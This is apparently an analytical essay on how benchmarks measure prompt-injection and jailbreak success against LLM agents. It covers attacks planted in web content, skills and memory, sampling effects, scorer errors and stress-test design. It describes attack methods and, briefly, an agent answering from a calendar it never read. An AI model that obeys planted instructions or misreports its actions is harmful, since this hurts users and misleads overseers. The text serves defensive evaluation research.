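*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of temperature for one attack. LAA, which uses the model's token probabilities to tune an attack text, succeeded on 2% of 50 requests to Llama-2-7B at temperature 0 and on 20% at temperature 1. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request after each failure, showed no clear trend with temperature.

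Park and colleagues mainly studied system prompts that give the model a personality, and they ran these tests at temperature 0. With the LAA attack texts unchanged, telling Llama-2-7B it was a conscientious person raised success from 2% to 58%. An anxious personality raised it to 44%, and an agreeable one to only 10%. Ordinary job roles, such as data analyst or writing coach, produced rates between 10% and 86%. None of these prompts mentioned safety or asked the model to ignore its rules.

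An agreeable personality, however, lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, another published attack, from 54% to 2% on Llama-3.1-8B. On two other sets of harmful requests, LAA never succeeded against Llama-2-7B with any of the personalities. The rise from 2% to 58% is therefore specific to one set of requests, one model and one attack.

The threshold model may explain such large jumps, because a small change in the agent's set-up could look much larger at temperature 0. If a persona raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 on every case, the greedy success rate rises from 0% to 100%, while the sampled rate rises by only 20 points. For LAA, the personas' success rates differed most at temperature 0 and moved closer together as the temperature rose. But for AutoDAN they were close together at temperature 0 and spread out at higher temperatures, which the threshold model does not predict.

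### Plain requests asked a hundred times

Retrying can expose unsafe behaviour even when the attacker doesn't disguise the request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak, using a temperature of 0.8, the default in the program that ran the model. With one response per request, none of the attacks succeeded by any of their three scoring methods. They then drew 100 responses to each request.

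| Scoring method | 1 response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase found | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language-model judge | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual check | Not reported | About 42% |

The first method counts any response without a listed refusal phrase, including gibberish, so its 100% means little. The 42% from the manual check is more believable but imprecise, because it rests on one person's informal judgement. More responses also give a scoring method more chances to make a mistake. If a judge mistakes one harmless response in 200 for a harmful one, it will wrongly mark about 39% of requests as broken after 100 harmless responses to each.

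If the language-model judge's 50% is accurate, the repeated-attempt formula shows that a chance of about 0.7% per response on every request could be enough to break half of the requests in 100 attempts at each. At that rate, a benchmark that ran the 50 requests once each would record no successes about 70% of the time, so an initial result of zero was quite likely even though the model was vulnerable to repeated requests.

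### What changes when the target is an agent

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to agents. Most of the models were small and open-weight, and Llama 2 is three years old. A jailbreak attacker also talks to the model directly and can immediately ask for another response, whereas someone who plants text on a web page usually has to wait for an agent to read it and cannot choose the temperature.

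When one planted text reaches many agents, its average chance of success matters more than how that chance varies between them. If 1,000 agents read the text and it works 0.5% of the time on average, the attacker can expect about five successes, whether the risk is the same for all of them or confined to a few. For an attacker targeting one company's agent, what matters is that agent's own chance of being hijacked. If that chance is 0, retrying the same text will never help, but if it is 2%, 50 independent attempts will succeed at least once 64% of the time.

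### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

A public competition reported in March 2026 provides much more evidence on agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people tried to hijack 13 models for a share of US$40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

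In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. The harness inserted the participant's text into a prepared conversation and let the agent respond. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the message. An attack that caused the action but was revealed in the message usually counted as a failure, so the success rates are lower than they would be under a rule like AgentDojo's.

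After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes per attempt, all models | 3.2% |
| Successes per attempt submitted for scoring | 12.8% |
| Models with at least one successful attack | 13 of 13 |
| Combinations of model and scenario broken | At least 298 of 533 (56%) |

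The first two rows differ because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for scoring, and they submitted only about a quarter.

The last row is a calculation from a benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues built afterwards. They took up to nine successful attacks from each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679, so at least 298 combinations had a successful attack. The true number is probably higher. If their reported average of seven attacks per combination excludes combinations with no successes, about 380 combinations, or 70%, had at least one.

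Attacks succeeded at least once against more than half of the combinations, although only about one attempt in 31 succeeded. Much of the difference comes from the number of attempts, which averaged about 510 per combination. Participants changed their texts, learned from failures and reused ideas that had worked on other models, so the attempts were not independent draws with a fixed success probability p. The repeated-attempt formula therefore cannot separate the effect of retrying from that of better writing.

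The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts on every model. Participants could succeed many times in the same scenario, so the number of scenarios they broke may not have risen at the same rate.

The success rates for individual models also partly reflect who attacked them. Participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models had 130 to 160 different attackers, which should have reduced the imbalance but not removed it.

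Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But other attackers with the same information might have done better, so the results are not a strict upper bound.

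A fixed harness could easily have missed the weaknesses in Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Suppose an evaluator had picked one competition attempt at random for each of the 41 scenarios and run it once against the model. If the 0.5% success rate applied equally in every scenario, the evaluator would have recorded no successes about 81% of the time. The per-attempt rate is still useful as a rough measure of attacker effort. Participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

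## Attacks that are never read, never finished or never counted

A user asked an agent running GPT-4o-mini about the week's meetings, and the agent checked the calendar and answered. The attack text was in the output of a contact search that the agent never ran. The model therefore had no attack to resist, but the harness still recorded the attack as failed.

### Payloads the agent does not reach

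*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* moved the payload to different points in 20 tasks. Each task has a planned sequence of three tools, and the harness added the payload to the output of one of them. The paper also tested a fourth and a fifth position, which the agent could reach only by making more tool calls than the task needs.

| Position | Followed | Reached, not followed | Not reached | Success, all runs | Success, exposed runs |
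|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% (12 of 18) |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% (4 of 7) |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% (2 of 7) |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% (0 of 4) |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% (0 of 1) |

Most of the fall from 60% to 20% comes from agents finishing early rather than from growing resistance. Early finishes cut the number of exposed agents from 18 to seven. If those seven had followed the payload as often as the agents at position 1, the attack success rate (ASR) at position 2 would have been 23%, close to the actual 20%.

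The same calculation also gives 23% at position 3, well above the actual 10%, so exposed agents may resist more as a task goes on. The paper suggests that earlier harmless results give the agent a firmer idea of what it is doing, but also notes that tasks long enough to reach a third tool may differ in other ways. With so few exposed runs, the difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.18).

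In the four tasks that involved reading a file, attacks succeeded in three when the payload was in the second tool result and in two when it was in the first, because the agent has to find a file before it can read it. A harness that always puts the payload in the first tool result therefore misses the most dangerous position for some tasks.

The exposure figures are estimates. The study counted an agent as exposed if it made at least as many tool calls as the payload's position. This can misclassify agents that repeat a tool or call tools out of order. In five combinations of task and position, a bug kept the payload out of the tool's output, and the published results count these as payloads the agent did not reach. Searching for the payload in the text that entered the model's context would avoid both problems.

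### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero

The same study recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 at any position. With the payload in the first tool's output, Haiku called no tool in nine of the 20 runs. In the other 11 it called at least one tool and did not follow the payload.

Haiku also called no tool in nine of the 20 runs that had no payload, so it was not avoiding tools in response to the attack. In the calendar task, it described the week's meetings "based on the calendar information I have", although it had not looked at the calendar. In all four deletion tasks, it declined, said it lacked permission or explained how to do the job by hand.

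The paper predicts that Haiku's ASR would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if the agent had to use its tools. Its own counts are evidence against this. None of Haiku's 11 exposed runs ended in a successful attack, compared with 12 of 18 for GPT-4o-mini, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference (p ≈ 0.0004).

Still, 11 runs with one style of wording cannot show that Haiku is safe. The 95% confidence interval for its conditional ASR extends to about 26%. The later positions add little evidence. Haiku made two or more tool calls in only 18 of the experiment's 120 runs, so it can have reached the payload in at most 18 of the 80 runs that placed one at positions 2 to 5.

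### Conditional success on newer agents

Missed payloads also affect results on much newer agents. *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted attacks in skills, which are packages of instructions, reference documents and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Some attacks did harm during the first task, while others silently changed the skill during that task and did harm when a later task reused it.

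A program checked whether the harm had occurred. GPT-5.4 then read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had opened, read or run the poisoned file. It agreed with a human on 97% of these judgments in a sample of 50 runs. The table gives the ASR over all runs and over only the runs where the agent engaged with the file.

| Model and agent | Immediate harm, all runs | Immediate harm, engaged | Delayed harm, all runs | Delayed harm, engaged |
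|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 27.4% | 41.3% | 9.4% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 52.4% | 62.6% | 51.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 86.3% | 90.7% | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 81.4% | 85.6% | 65.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI | 63.8% | 81.7% | 45.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-3.6 27B, OpenCode | 53.9% | 68.4% | 51.6% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.2, OpenCode | 52.0% | 62.9% | 42.4% | 58.8% |
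| Kimi K2.6, OpenCode | 48.8% | 62.0% | 32.8% | 58.0% |

For delayed harm, Opus 4.7 looks more than five times as safe as Sonnet 4.6 over all runs, but less than twice as safe in runs where the agent engaged with the file. Counting only those runs makes far less difference for the two GPT models, because their agents nearly always used the poisoned file. Ning and colleagues left out files that agents opened in fewer than 30% of ordinary runs, so for immediate harm an attacker who poisoned a file at random would probably reach fewer agents than these figures imply.

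A conditional ASR can also exclude runs in which the agent resisted the attack. In some of these attacks, one file directs the agent to a second file that contains the payload. If the agent distrusts the first file and never opens the second, the calculation leaves out that run, even though the agent did what a user would want.

The delayed-harm results for Opus suggest that some refusals were left out in this way. The published percentages fit 17 successes in 41 engaged runs, so the attack failed in the other 24. But Opus refused in 27 of all 192 runs (14.1%). Unless some attacks succeeded despite a refusal, at least three refusals came in runs that the conditional ASR excludes.

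For coding agents, running a file also has to count as exposure. Ning and colleagues found that agents often execute a skill's scripts without reading them, and that attacks hidden in scripts succeeded more often than those in documents. An attack in a script can therefore work even if the model never reads the payload.

### Attacks that break off

After reading a payload, an agent may run out of steps, lack the skill to finish or produce a tool call that the software cannot parse. Zhan and colleagues encountered the last of these problems in 2024 when they ran InjecAgent on weaker models. Many outputs broke the required format, repeated the user's tool call or had no useful content, so the team reported the attack success rate both over all outputs and over valid ones.

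| Agent, 2024 | Valid outputs, no attack | Valid outputs, attack | ASR, all outputs | ASR, valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 100.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.4% | 45.1% | 39.2% | 86.9% |
| Claude 2 | 98.0% | 59.8% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 23.3% | 23.6% |

Llama 2 13B is among the safest agents if the roughly nine successful attacks on it are divided by 1,054 cases, but one of the less safe ones if they are divided by 18. The first rate is low mostly because the model's output was broken. The second rests on so few cases that its 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 71%, and those 18 cases may not be typical of the rest.

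The attack seems to have caused many of the invalid outputs, since the same model's outputs were all valid in a smaller test with harmless tool results. Dropping invalid outputs therefore removes cases that the attack affected, though not in the way the attacker wanted. Reporting both rates and the number of invalid outputs lets a reader see this. The choice of rate hardly mattered for GPT-4, and current models make fewer formatting mistakes, but the problem can return with a small model or an unfamiliar tool format.

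An attack can also go unfinished because its instructions omit a detail the tool requires. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 first wrote for InjecAgent had this flaw. One was to sell Bitcoin, but it didn't specify for which currency, so even a fully obedient agent would have had to ask. Zhan and colleagues filled in the missing details by hand, because such failures would not have shown that the agent resisted the attack.

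Longer attacks give an agent more chances to stop partway. In InjecAgent's valid data-theft cases, Claude 2 fetched the private data 26.5% of the time but completed the theft only 14.8% of the time. GPT-4 with OpenAI's built-in tool calling fetched the data in 10.1% of cases and sent it to the attacker whenever it did. A harness that logged only completed thefts would understate the difference between the two models.

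Limiting the number of turns probably did little to stop attacks in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection*, which tested limits of three, five and seven turns on GPT-4o-mini. The paper contradicts itself, however. Its results table gives success rates of 60%, 60% and 65%, and its abstract says the limit made no difference. But according to a diagram of the study design, the lowest limit blocks attacks, with success rates of 10%, 65% and 65% when the payload is at position 1. The diagram is probably wrong, because the separate counts of followed, resisted and missed payloads agree with the table.

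The finding applies only to short tasks. Most agents finished these tasks within three tool calls, and many successful attacks needed only one call after the payload, so even the lowest limit rarely mattered. The finding is weak evidence about an attack that takes ten steps in a harness that stops after 15.

Weak agents do not always look safe. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had slightly lower attack success rates (a correlation of −0.28), though with 19 models this could be due to chance.

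Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher ASRs (a correlation of about 0.50), perhaps because they read more payloads and finish more of the instructions in them. But within a single model, attacks were no more successful on tasks with longer ordinary runs, so the extra steps cannot fully explain the higher ASRs.

### Harm that comes in a later interaction

Most harnesses stop after the agent answers one request, so they miss attacks that take effect during a later one. Earlier tests of memory found that planted content could still influence an agent after the session ended. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PLANT, PERSIST, TRIGGER*, measured how often such influence leads to harm. In what they call a sleeper attack, the agent stores planted content during one request, and a later, harmless request triggers it.

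The benchmark keeps the planted content in the conversation history, a memory store or the agent's skills. It compares these attacks with a direct attack, which has to succeed during the first request. The table gives success rates for planted instructions, with 162 cases in each cell.

| Model | Direct attack | Later, from history | Later, from memory | Later, from skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
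| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 37.7% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9% | 74.1% | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7% | 13.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1% | 13.0% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |

Five of the seven models have a direct ASR below 7%, so a conventional harness would hardly distinguish them. In a later interaction, the ASR reaches 92.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 35% for GPT-5.4, while Qwen3.5-Flash never exceeds 13.0%. Qwen3.5-Flash completed 66.0% of the users' tasks under attack, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash, so a general inability to complete tasks doesn't explain its low ASR.

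Qwen3.5-Flash did much worse when the planted content was a false fact. Direct attacks of this type succeeded in 0.7% of cases, but attacks that left false facts in the conversation history succeeded in 80.0%. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete a product whose ID the agent had saved earlier. The attacker had supplied that ID, so the agent used the correct tool on the wrong product.

Even a harness that includes one later request can stop too soon to count an attack that would eventually succeed. In tests with planted instructions and a memory store, agents wrote to memory in 84.1% of runs but took the harmful action in only 32.4%. Li and colleagues then gave some of the failed attacks another chance in a new session, with no new planted text. On Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised success among runs with a successful write from 41.0% to 85.6%.

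These results do not isolate the effect of delay, because each kind of storage had its own attack template and some of the difference from direct attacks may come from wording. In the main benchmark, another language model simulated the agent's tools. But in a smaller test with real files, databases and web requests in the coding agent OpenCode, sleeper attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases on Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% on DeepSeek-V3.2, so the weakness is not confined to simulated tools.

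### Successes that the scorer misses

Once an attack has succeeded, the harness still has to detect it. A common method is to search the agent's tool calls for a particular string, such as the attacker's email address. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection* uses this method and acknowledges that it counts partial compliance as resistance. If an agent forwards the data but gets the address wrong, the harness records the same result as if the agent had ignored the payload.

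An end-state check looks for the harm itself, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server. A language-model judge reads the record of the run and can recognise forms of compliance that no rule covers. *INFUSE* uses programs and a judge on the same runs. The programs inspect the system before the harness shuts it down, mostly for particular changes, network requests and command patterns. The judge counts an attack as successful if the planted text influenced the agent's actions or decisions, but not if the agent merely noticed or quoted it.

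The programs measured an average ASR of 15.4%, and the judge measured 19.6%. The programs may have missed real successes, or the judge may have counted agents that started to obey but never caused the harm. The averages can't show which happened, because the two methods measure slightly different things. They also don't show how often the methods disagree about individual runs, because opposite errors cancel out.

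Both figures come from one simple agent that issues a single command per turn, and Nguyen and colleagues say the absolute rates apply only to that set-up. They also report that explicit refusals made up at most 1.0% of runs for any model. By the judge's count, therefore, roughly four in five attacks ended with neither a compromise nor an explicit refusal. Some of those agents will have ignored the payload without saying so, but the two headline rates do not distinguish them from agents that never saw it or failed to finish.

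### Successes that did not happen

Scorers also count some failed attacks as successes. An early version of the scorer in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection* recorded a success if the attacker's address appeared anywhere in the run and the agent used any tool that takes an action. Because the payload contains the address, an agent that read the payload, ignored it and sent the email the user had asked for could count as hijacked. The error added five false successes across the studies before the author corrected it.

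Precise checks of the end state can also be wrong. Ning and colleagues had an AI agent write both the attacks and the programs that score them, then discarded about 30% of the results as faulty. In 6% of the discarded cases, the main fault was a scoring program that reported harm where there was none.

False successes matter most on models that resist nearly everything. Let p be the true ASR, s the share of real successes that the scorer counts, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

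measured ASR = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a scorer misses one in five successful attacks (s = 0.8) and wrongly counts one in 100 failed attacks as successful (f = 0.01).

| True ASR | Real successes counted | False successes | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 0.8% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 0.5% | 40.5% |

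The same scorer overstates the ASR of the two resistant models and understates that of the two vulnerable ones. The errors cancel at a true ASR of about 4.8%. A harness that reports 1% on a recent model may therefore overstate attack success for the texts it tests, even if better texts would succeed far more often.

A judge's overall agreement with humans can hide this problem. When failed attacks make up 98% of a sample, a judge that calls everything a failure agrees with a perfect scorer 98% of the time. Li and colleagues found commercial language-model judges too unreliable for their purpose, so they wrote rules to check the order of the agent's actions and key values, such as the recipient. In an audit of 100 cases, 97% of the decisions about attack success agreed. That is enough to establish a rate of 80%, but it is little help in determining whether the direct ASR of 0.7% for false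 facts is really zero or 2%.

A scorer that doesn't check whether an agent's results are correct can rate them too high or too low. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited ComtradeBench, a general agent benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scorer checks the format of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, but never compares the records with the correct ones. It gave 0.987 out of 1 to both a correct set of records and an invented one. It also took 0.398 off the score for correct records when the agent's account of them was wrong.

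The researchers had preregistered a stress test of how agents cope with faults, including the scoring rule. The rule was still invalid, because the expected effect appeared under it but disappeared when they compared the same runs with the correct records.

ComtradeBench contains no attacks, but a harness that relies on an agent's report of its actions could make the same mistakes. An agent may report that it sent a file when the call failed, or that it finished a task without mentioning an extra transfer it made.

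Better scoring alone did not fix the benchmark. All seven models in one comparison tied under both scorers because the original scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Scores differed only when Zhang and colleagues also let the models make those decisions. An attack harness could have the same flaw if its own code performs the step at which a careful model would have stopped.

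### What to log for each episode

A harness can separate these outcomes if it keeps the following for every episode.

| What to log | Error it helps to catch |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool's output contained the payload | A delivery bug that looks like resistance |
| Whether the payload entered the model's context or the agent ran the file containing it, and at which call | An unread payload that looks like resistance |
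| The number of valid and malformed tool calls | Broken output that looks like resistance |
| Why the run ended: an answer, a refusal, a question, a step limit or a technical error | An interrupted attack that looks like a rejected one |
| Whether the agent completed the user's task | An agent that seems safe because it does nothing |
| Which steps of the attack the agent attempted and which it completed | Partial compliance that looks like resistance |
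| Changes to memory, skills and settings | Harm that would come in a later interaction |
| Each scorer's verdict and the evidence for it | Missed successes and false ones |

Counting each failed attack once, at the earliest point where it failed, makes the counts add up to the number of episodes. A reader can then calculate the ASR over all runs, exposed runs or valid outputs. Explicit refusals need their own count, because an agent can refuse before it reaches the payload, as Opus 4.7 seems to have done.

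Storing the full record of every run also helps, because an evaluator can then correct a faulty scorer without running the agent again. The five combinations that never received their payload are harder to repair, because rescoring cannot show what the agent would have done after reading it.

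## Designing a stress test that isolates the cause

A benchmark log shows where each attack stopped, but not whether a different text, agent or number of attempts would have taken it further. To find out, an evaluator can add a stress test, which is a run under conditions chosen to make attacks succeed more often. It supplements the main sweep, which compares all the models on the full fixed set of cases. Changing every condition at once will probably raise the attack success rate (ASR), but it won't show which part of the harness had kept the rate low.

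### Changing one thing at a time

The log of the main sweep suggests what to change first.

| Where most attacks stop | What to change first |
|---|---|
| The agent never reads the payload | The payload's position or the user's task |
| The agent reads the payload and carries on with its task | The form of the payload or the number of attempts |
| The agent starts to obey but does not finish | The tools, permissions or step limit |
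| The agent finishes but the scorer records a failure | The scorer, applied to the saved records |

The evaluator then runs the old and new conditions on the same cases, with the same model version, decoding settings and scorer. Rerunning the old condition, instead of reusing an earlier result, guards against unnoticed changes in the model or server.

Some changes combine more than one cause. For instance, an adaptive attack with 64 attempts both rewrites the text and retries it. A third condition, in which the harness sends the original text 64 times unchanged, separates the two. The difference in attack success between one attempt and 64 identical ones measures the effect of retrying, and any further gain from the adaptive attack measures the effect of rewriting.

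Tests of defences can also leave the cause unclear. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETA, a defence that trains agents to check each action against the user's request. An adaptive attack succeeded in 17.5% of cases against a version trained only on generated attacks, and in 7.5% against the full version. The full version adds the reasoning step and a different set of training rewards, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

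### Comparing the same cases in pairs

Running both conditions on the same cases lets the evaluator look at each case twice. Here is an invented result for 200 cases.

| | New condition succeeds | New condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old condition succeeds | 19 | 1 |
| Old condition fails | 11 | 169 |

The ASR rises from 10% to 15%. If these were two unrelated samples of 200 cases, the rise could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.17). But only 12 cases changed, 11 of them in the same direction. If the new condition made no difference, each changed case would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would happen only about 0.6% of the time (exact McNemar's test).

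The test assumes the cases are independent, but they often aren't. AgentDojo reuses each attacker's goal with many user tasks, so all 11 new successes might come from one goal. For this reason, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat all runs of one task as a single unit in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, and warn that more runs of the same tasks do not replace new tasks. In AgentDojo, an evaluator can also check whether the rise remains when they leave out each goal in turn.

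Repeats are still useful for measuring noise. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running the same attacks three times at temperature 0 on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, the ASR without a defence averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, so a six-point difference between two single runs would mean very little.

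### Checking that the harness can register a success

If the ASR is zero under both conditions, the agent may be resisting the attacks or the harness may be broken. To help tell which, the evaluator runs the same harness on an agent known to be vulnerable, with a payload known to hijack it, as a positive control. If the ASR is still zero, the fault is probably in the payload delivery, the tools or the scorer. A run with no payload checks for false positives, since any attack success it records must be an error.

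One positive control for the whole benchmark may not be enough. In the Workspace environment, Narisetty and colleagues recorded no successful attacks even without a defence. In the record of a calendar task, they found that the payload had reached the agent, which ignored it and answered the user's question. When they gave the agent the attacker's six goals as ordinary requests, it could achieve only three. A delivery fault therefore does not fully explain the lack of successful attacks, but the agent would probably have failed at the other three goals even if it had tried to obey.

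The Workspace results could not show whether the defence helped, because no attacks succeeded there even without it. Including Workspace in an average with the other two environments also lowers the average ASR by a third in every condition.

A control that almost always succeeds shows that the harness can register a success, but not that it can detect a modest weakness. Xu and colleagues therefore planted a known weakness in test data with 200 independent tasks and ran their whole procedure many times. The procedure picked out the right type of task in 92.1% of trials and confirmed the weakness in 70.1% of those. Overall, it found the weakness in 64.6% of trials, so it would miss a real weakness of that size about a third of the time.

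### When two changes work only together

Changing one factor at a time can miss a weakness that appears only when two factors change together. The attack success rates (ASRs) in this table are invented, and each cell represents 100 cases.

| Agent profile | Standard payload | Payload that looks like part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user when details are missing | 1% | 3% |
| Must act without asking | 4% | 30% |

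Changing only the payload adds two successes, and changing only the profile adds three. Even if no success became a failure, the paired test would give p-values of 0.5 and 0.25. An evaluator who made only these two comparisons would reasonably conclude that neither change mattered much, and would miss the 30% result.

The separate effects of the two changes do not predict their combined effect. If the effects added, the ASR with both changes would be 6%. If the payload affected only whether the agent took up the instruction, and the profile affected only whether it finished, the effects would multiply, giving 1% × 3 × 4 = 12%. A rate of 30% suggests that the changes also reinforce each other. For instance, an agent that can't ask for a missing account number may be especially likely to accept one from the payload.

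The weakness comes from the combination of payload and profile, so giving either factor its own share of the rise would be misleading. Changing the payload adds two points with the first profile and 26 with the second. Changing the profile adds three points with the standard payload and 27 with the other one. An evaluator who changed one factor at a time would therefore credit almost the whole rise to whichever factor they changed last.

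Published tests sometimes leave one of the four cells empty. *Render Before Reading*, for instance, did not test adaptive attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt.

Testing every combination of five factors with two settings each takes 32 runs of the case set. A shorter plan starts by comparing the original set-up with one in which all five factors have changed. If the ASR jumps, the evaluator restores one factor at a time, for a total of seven runs. In the invented example, restoring either factor brings the ASR down from 30% to 3% or 4%, which shows that the weakness appears only when both factors are changed. This plan can fail when one change cancels another. On Kimi K2, for example, forged message markers worked less well when the payload also contained a made-up conversation.

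### Cases chosen because they are vulnerable

Adaptive attacks require a lot of resources, so evaluators often run them on a small set of cases. How they choose those cases can by itself raise the attack success rate.

He et al. ran fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, ten from each environment. They chose the 40 separately for each model, from cases in which at least one simple fixed text had already hijacked the undefended model, and preferred those in which the agent also completed the user's task. The table gives the ASR of the most effective attack on Qwen3-4B, out of five fixed texts and six adaptive methods.

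| Defence | Best fixed text, 420 cases | Best adaptive method, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON, which compares the run with a masked one | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

Average attack success across the seven existing defences in the study rises from 21.7% to 41.8%. He and colleagues present this rise as evidence that static benchmarks overestimate robustness. But the attacks, the number of attempts and the cases all changed at once, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone.

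A rough calculation suggests that the choice of cases could matter a lot. The most effective of the simple texts used for selection succeeded in 17.4% of cases without a defence. If that figure refers to the same 420 cases, at least 73 of them were eligible. The best fixed text against MELON succeeded in 25 cases. If all 25 were among those 73, its success rate among them would be about 34%, slightly more than the 30% for the best adaptive method. Selection could then explain MELON's entire gap. The same assumption gives 33% for PIGuard, well below the adaptive result of 50%, so adaptation or extra attempts probably mattered there.

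Reporting the fixed texts' results on the same 40 cases would remove this uncertainty with few extra runs. Testing five texts takes 200 runs per defence, whereas one of the adaptive methods may use up to 8,000.

The published results show that adaptive attacks can get past these defences. The best method broke 20 of the 40 cases protected by PIGuard, and each was a real failure regardless of how the researchers chose the case. Comparing defences on one model is also reasonable, because they all faced the same cases. The most effective method against both MetaSecAlign and RETA broke 10 cases on the first and 3 on the second. This comparison may be biased, because RETA's training began with the same kinds of text that He and colleagues used to select the cases, although it used different tasks.

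The results can't give an adaptive ASR for all 420 cases. They also can't support a clean comparison between Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the study's other model, because each had its own set of 40 cases.

### Search on one set, measure on another

Choosing the best attack after seeing the results creates another bias. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 payloads on 40 cases, and every payload has a true success rate of 5%. Some will do better than others by luck. If the results are independent, the best payload will, on average, succeed on about 12% of the cases. Its expected success rate on new cases is still 5%.

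Xu and colleagues found a similar disappearance in a study of agent performance without attacks. They tested three ways of organising an agent on 80 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated user. They ran each task twice in each set-up, for a total of 480 episodes.

Before looking at the results, the researchers put 40 tasks in a discovery set and 40 in a confirmation set. On the discovery tasks, adding a planner and a verifier to Qwen3-8B raised its success rate by 3.75 percentage points over a basic agent. On the confirmation tasks, the gain was 0.0. The discovery gain was a net difference of only three episodes out of 80, so it is unsurprising that it disappeared. A team that used all its tasks for discovery might have adopted the verifier.

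Xu and colleagues also looked for types of task on which the added steps gave less of an advantage. Their procedure had to find similar types when they resampled the discovery tasks, but its stability score never exceeded 0.37, and the required score was 0.60, so they made no claim about any type of task. Failing to confirm an effect doesn't show that the effect is zero, and they say that 40 confirmation tasks give little power to detect differences large enough to matter in practice.

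In a stress test, the evaluator should search for payloads and profiles on one set of cases, fix the choice, and then measure the ASR once on another set. Where possible, the two sets should have no user tasks or attacker goals in common, because a payload tuned to one goal may do well on every case that contains it. If the result is disappointing and the evaluator searches again, the next measurement needs fresh cases, because reusing the old ones would make them part of the search.

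The rule applies to claims about how well a payload or profile works in general. An attacker who searches separately on each case, as in *BrowseSafe++*, has shown that those cases can be broken. That claim doesn't require a second set of cases, but any claim about other cases still depends on how the evaluator chose the first set.

### What an automated search does

Language models now write many of the payloads for stress tests. To interpret the results, a reader needs to know what the search for payloads starts with, what feedback it uses from each attempt, how many attempts are allowed and when it stops.

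Damianakis and Psounis's AutoPI gives an attacking model the user's request, the attacker's goal and a catalogue of injection techniques. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an ordinary agent benchmark and a record of the agent doing a task without an attack. It finds text that an outsider could control and sets a goal that the outsider has no right to bring about.

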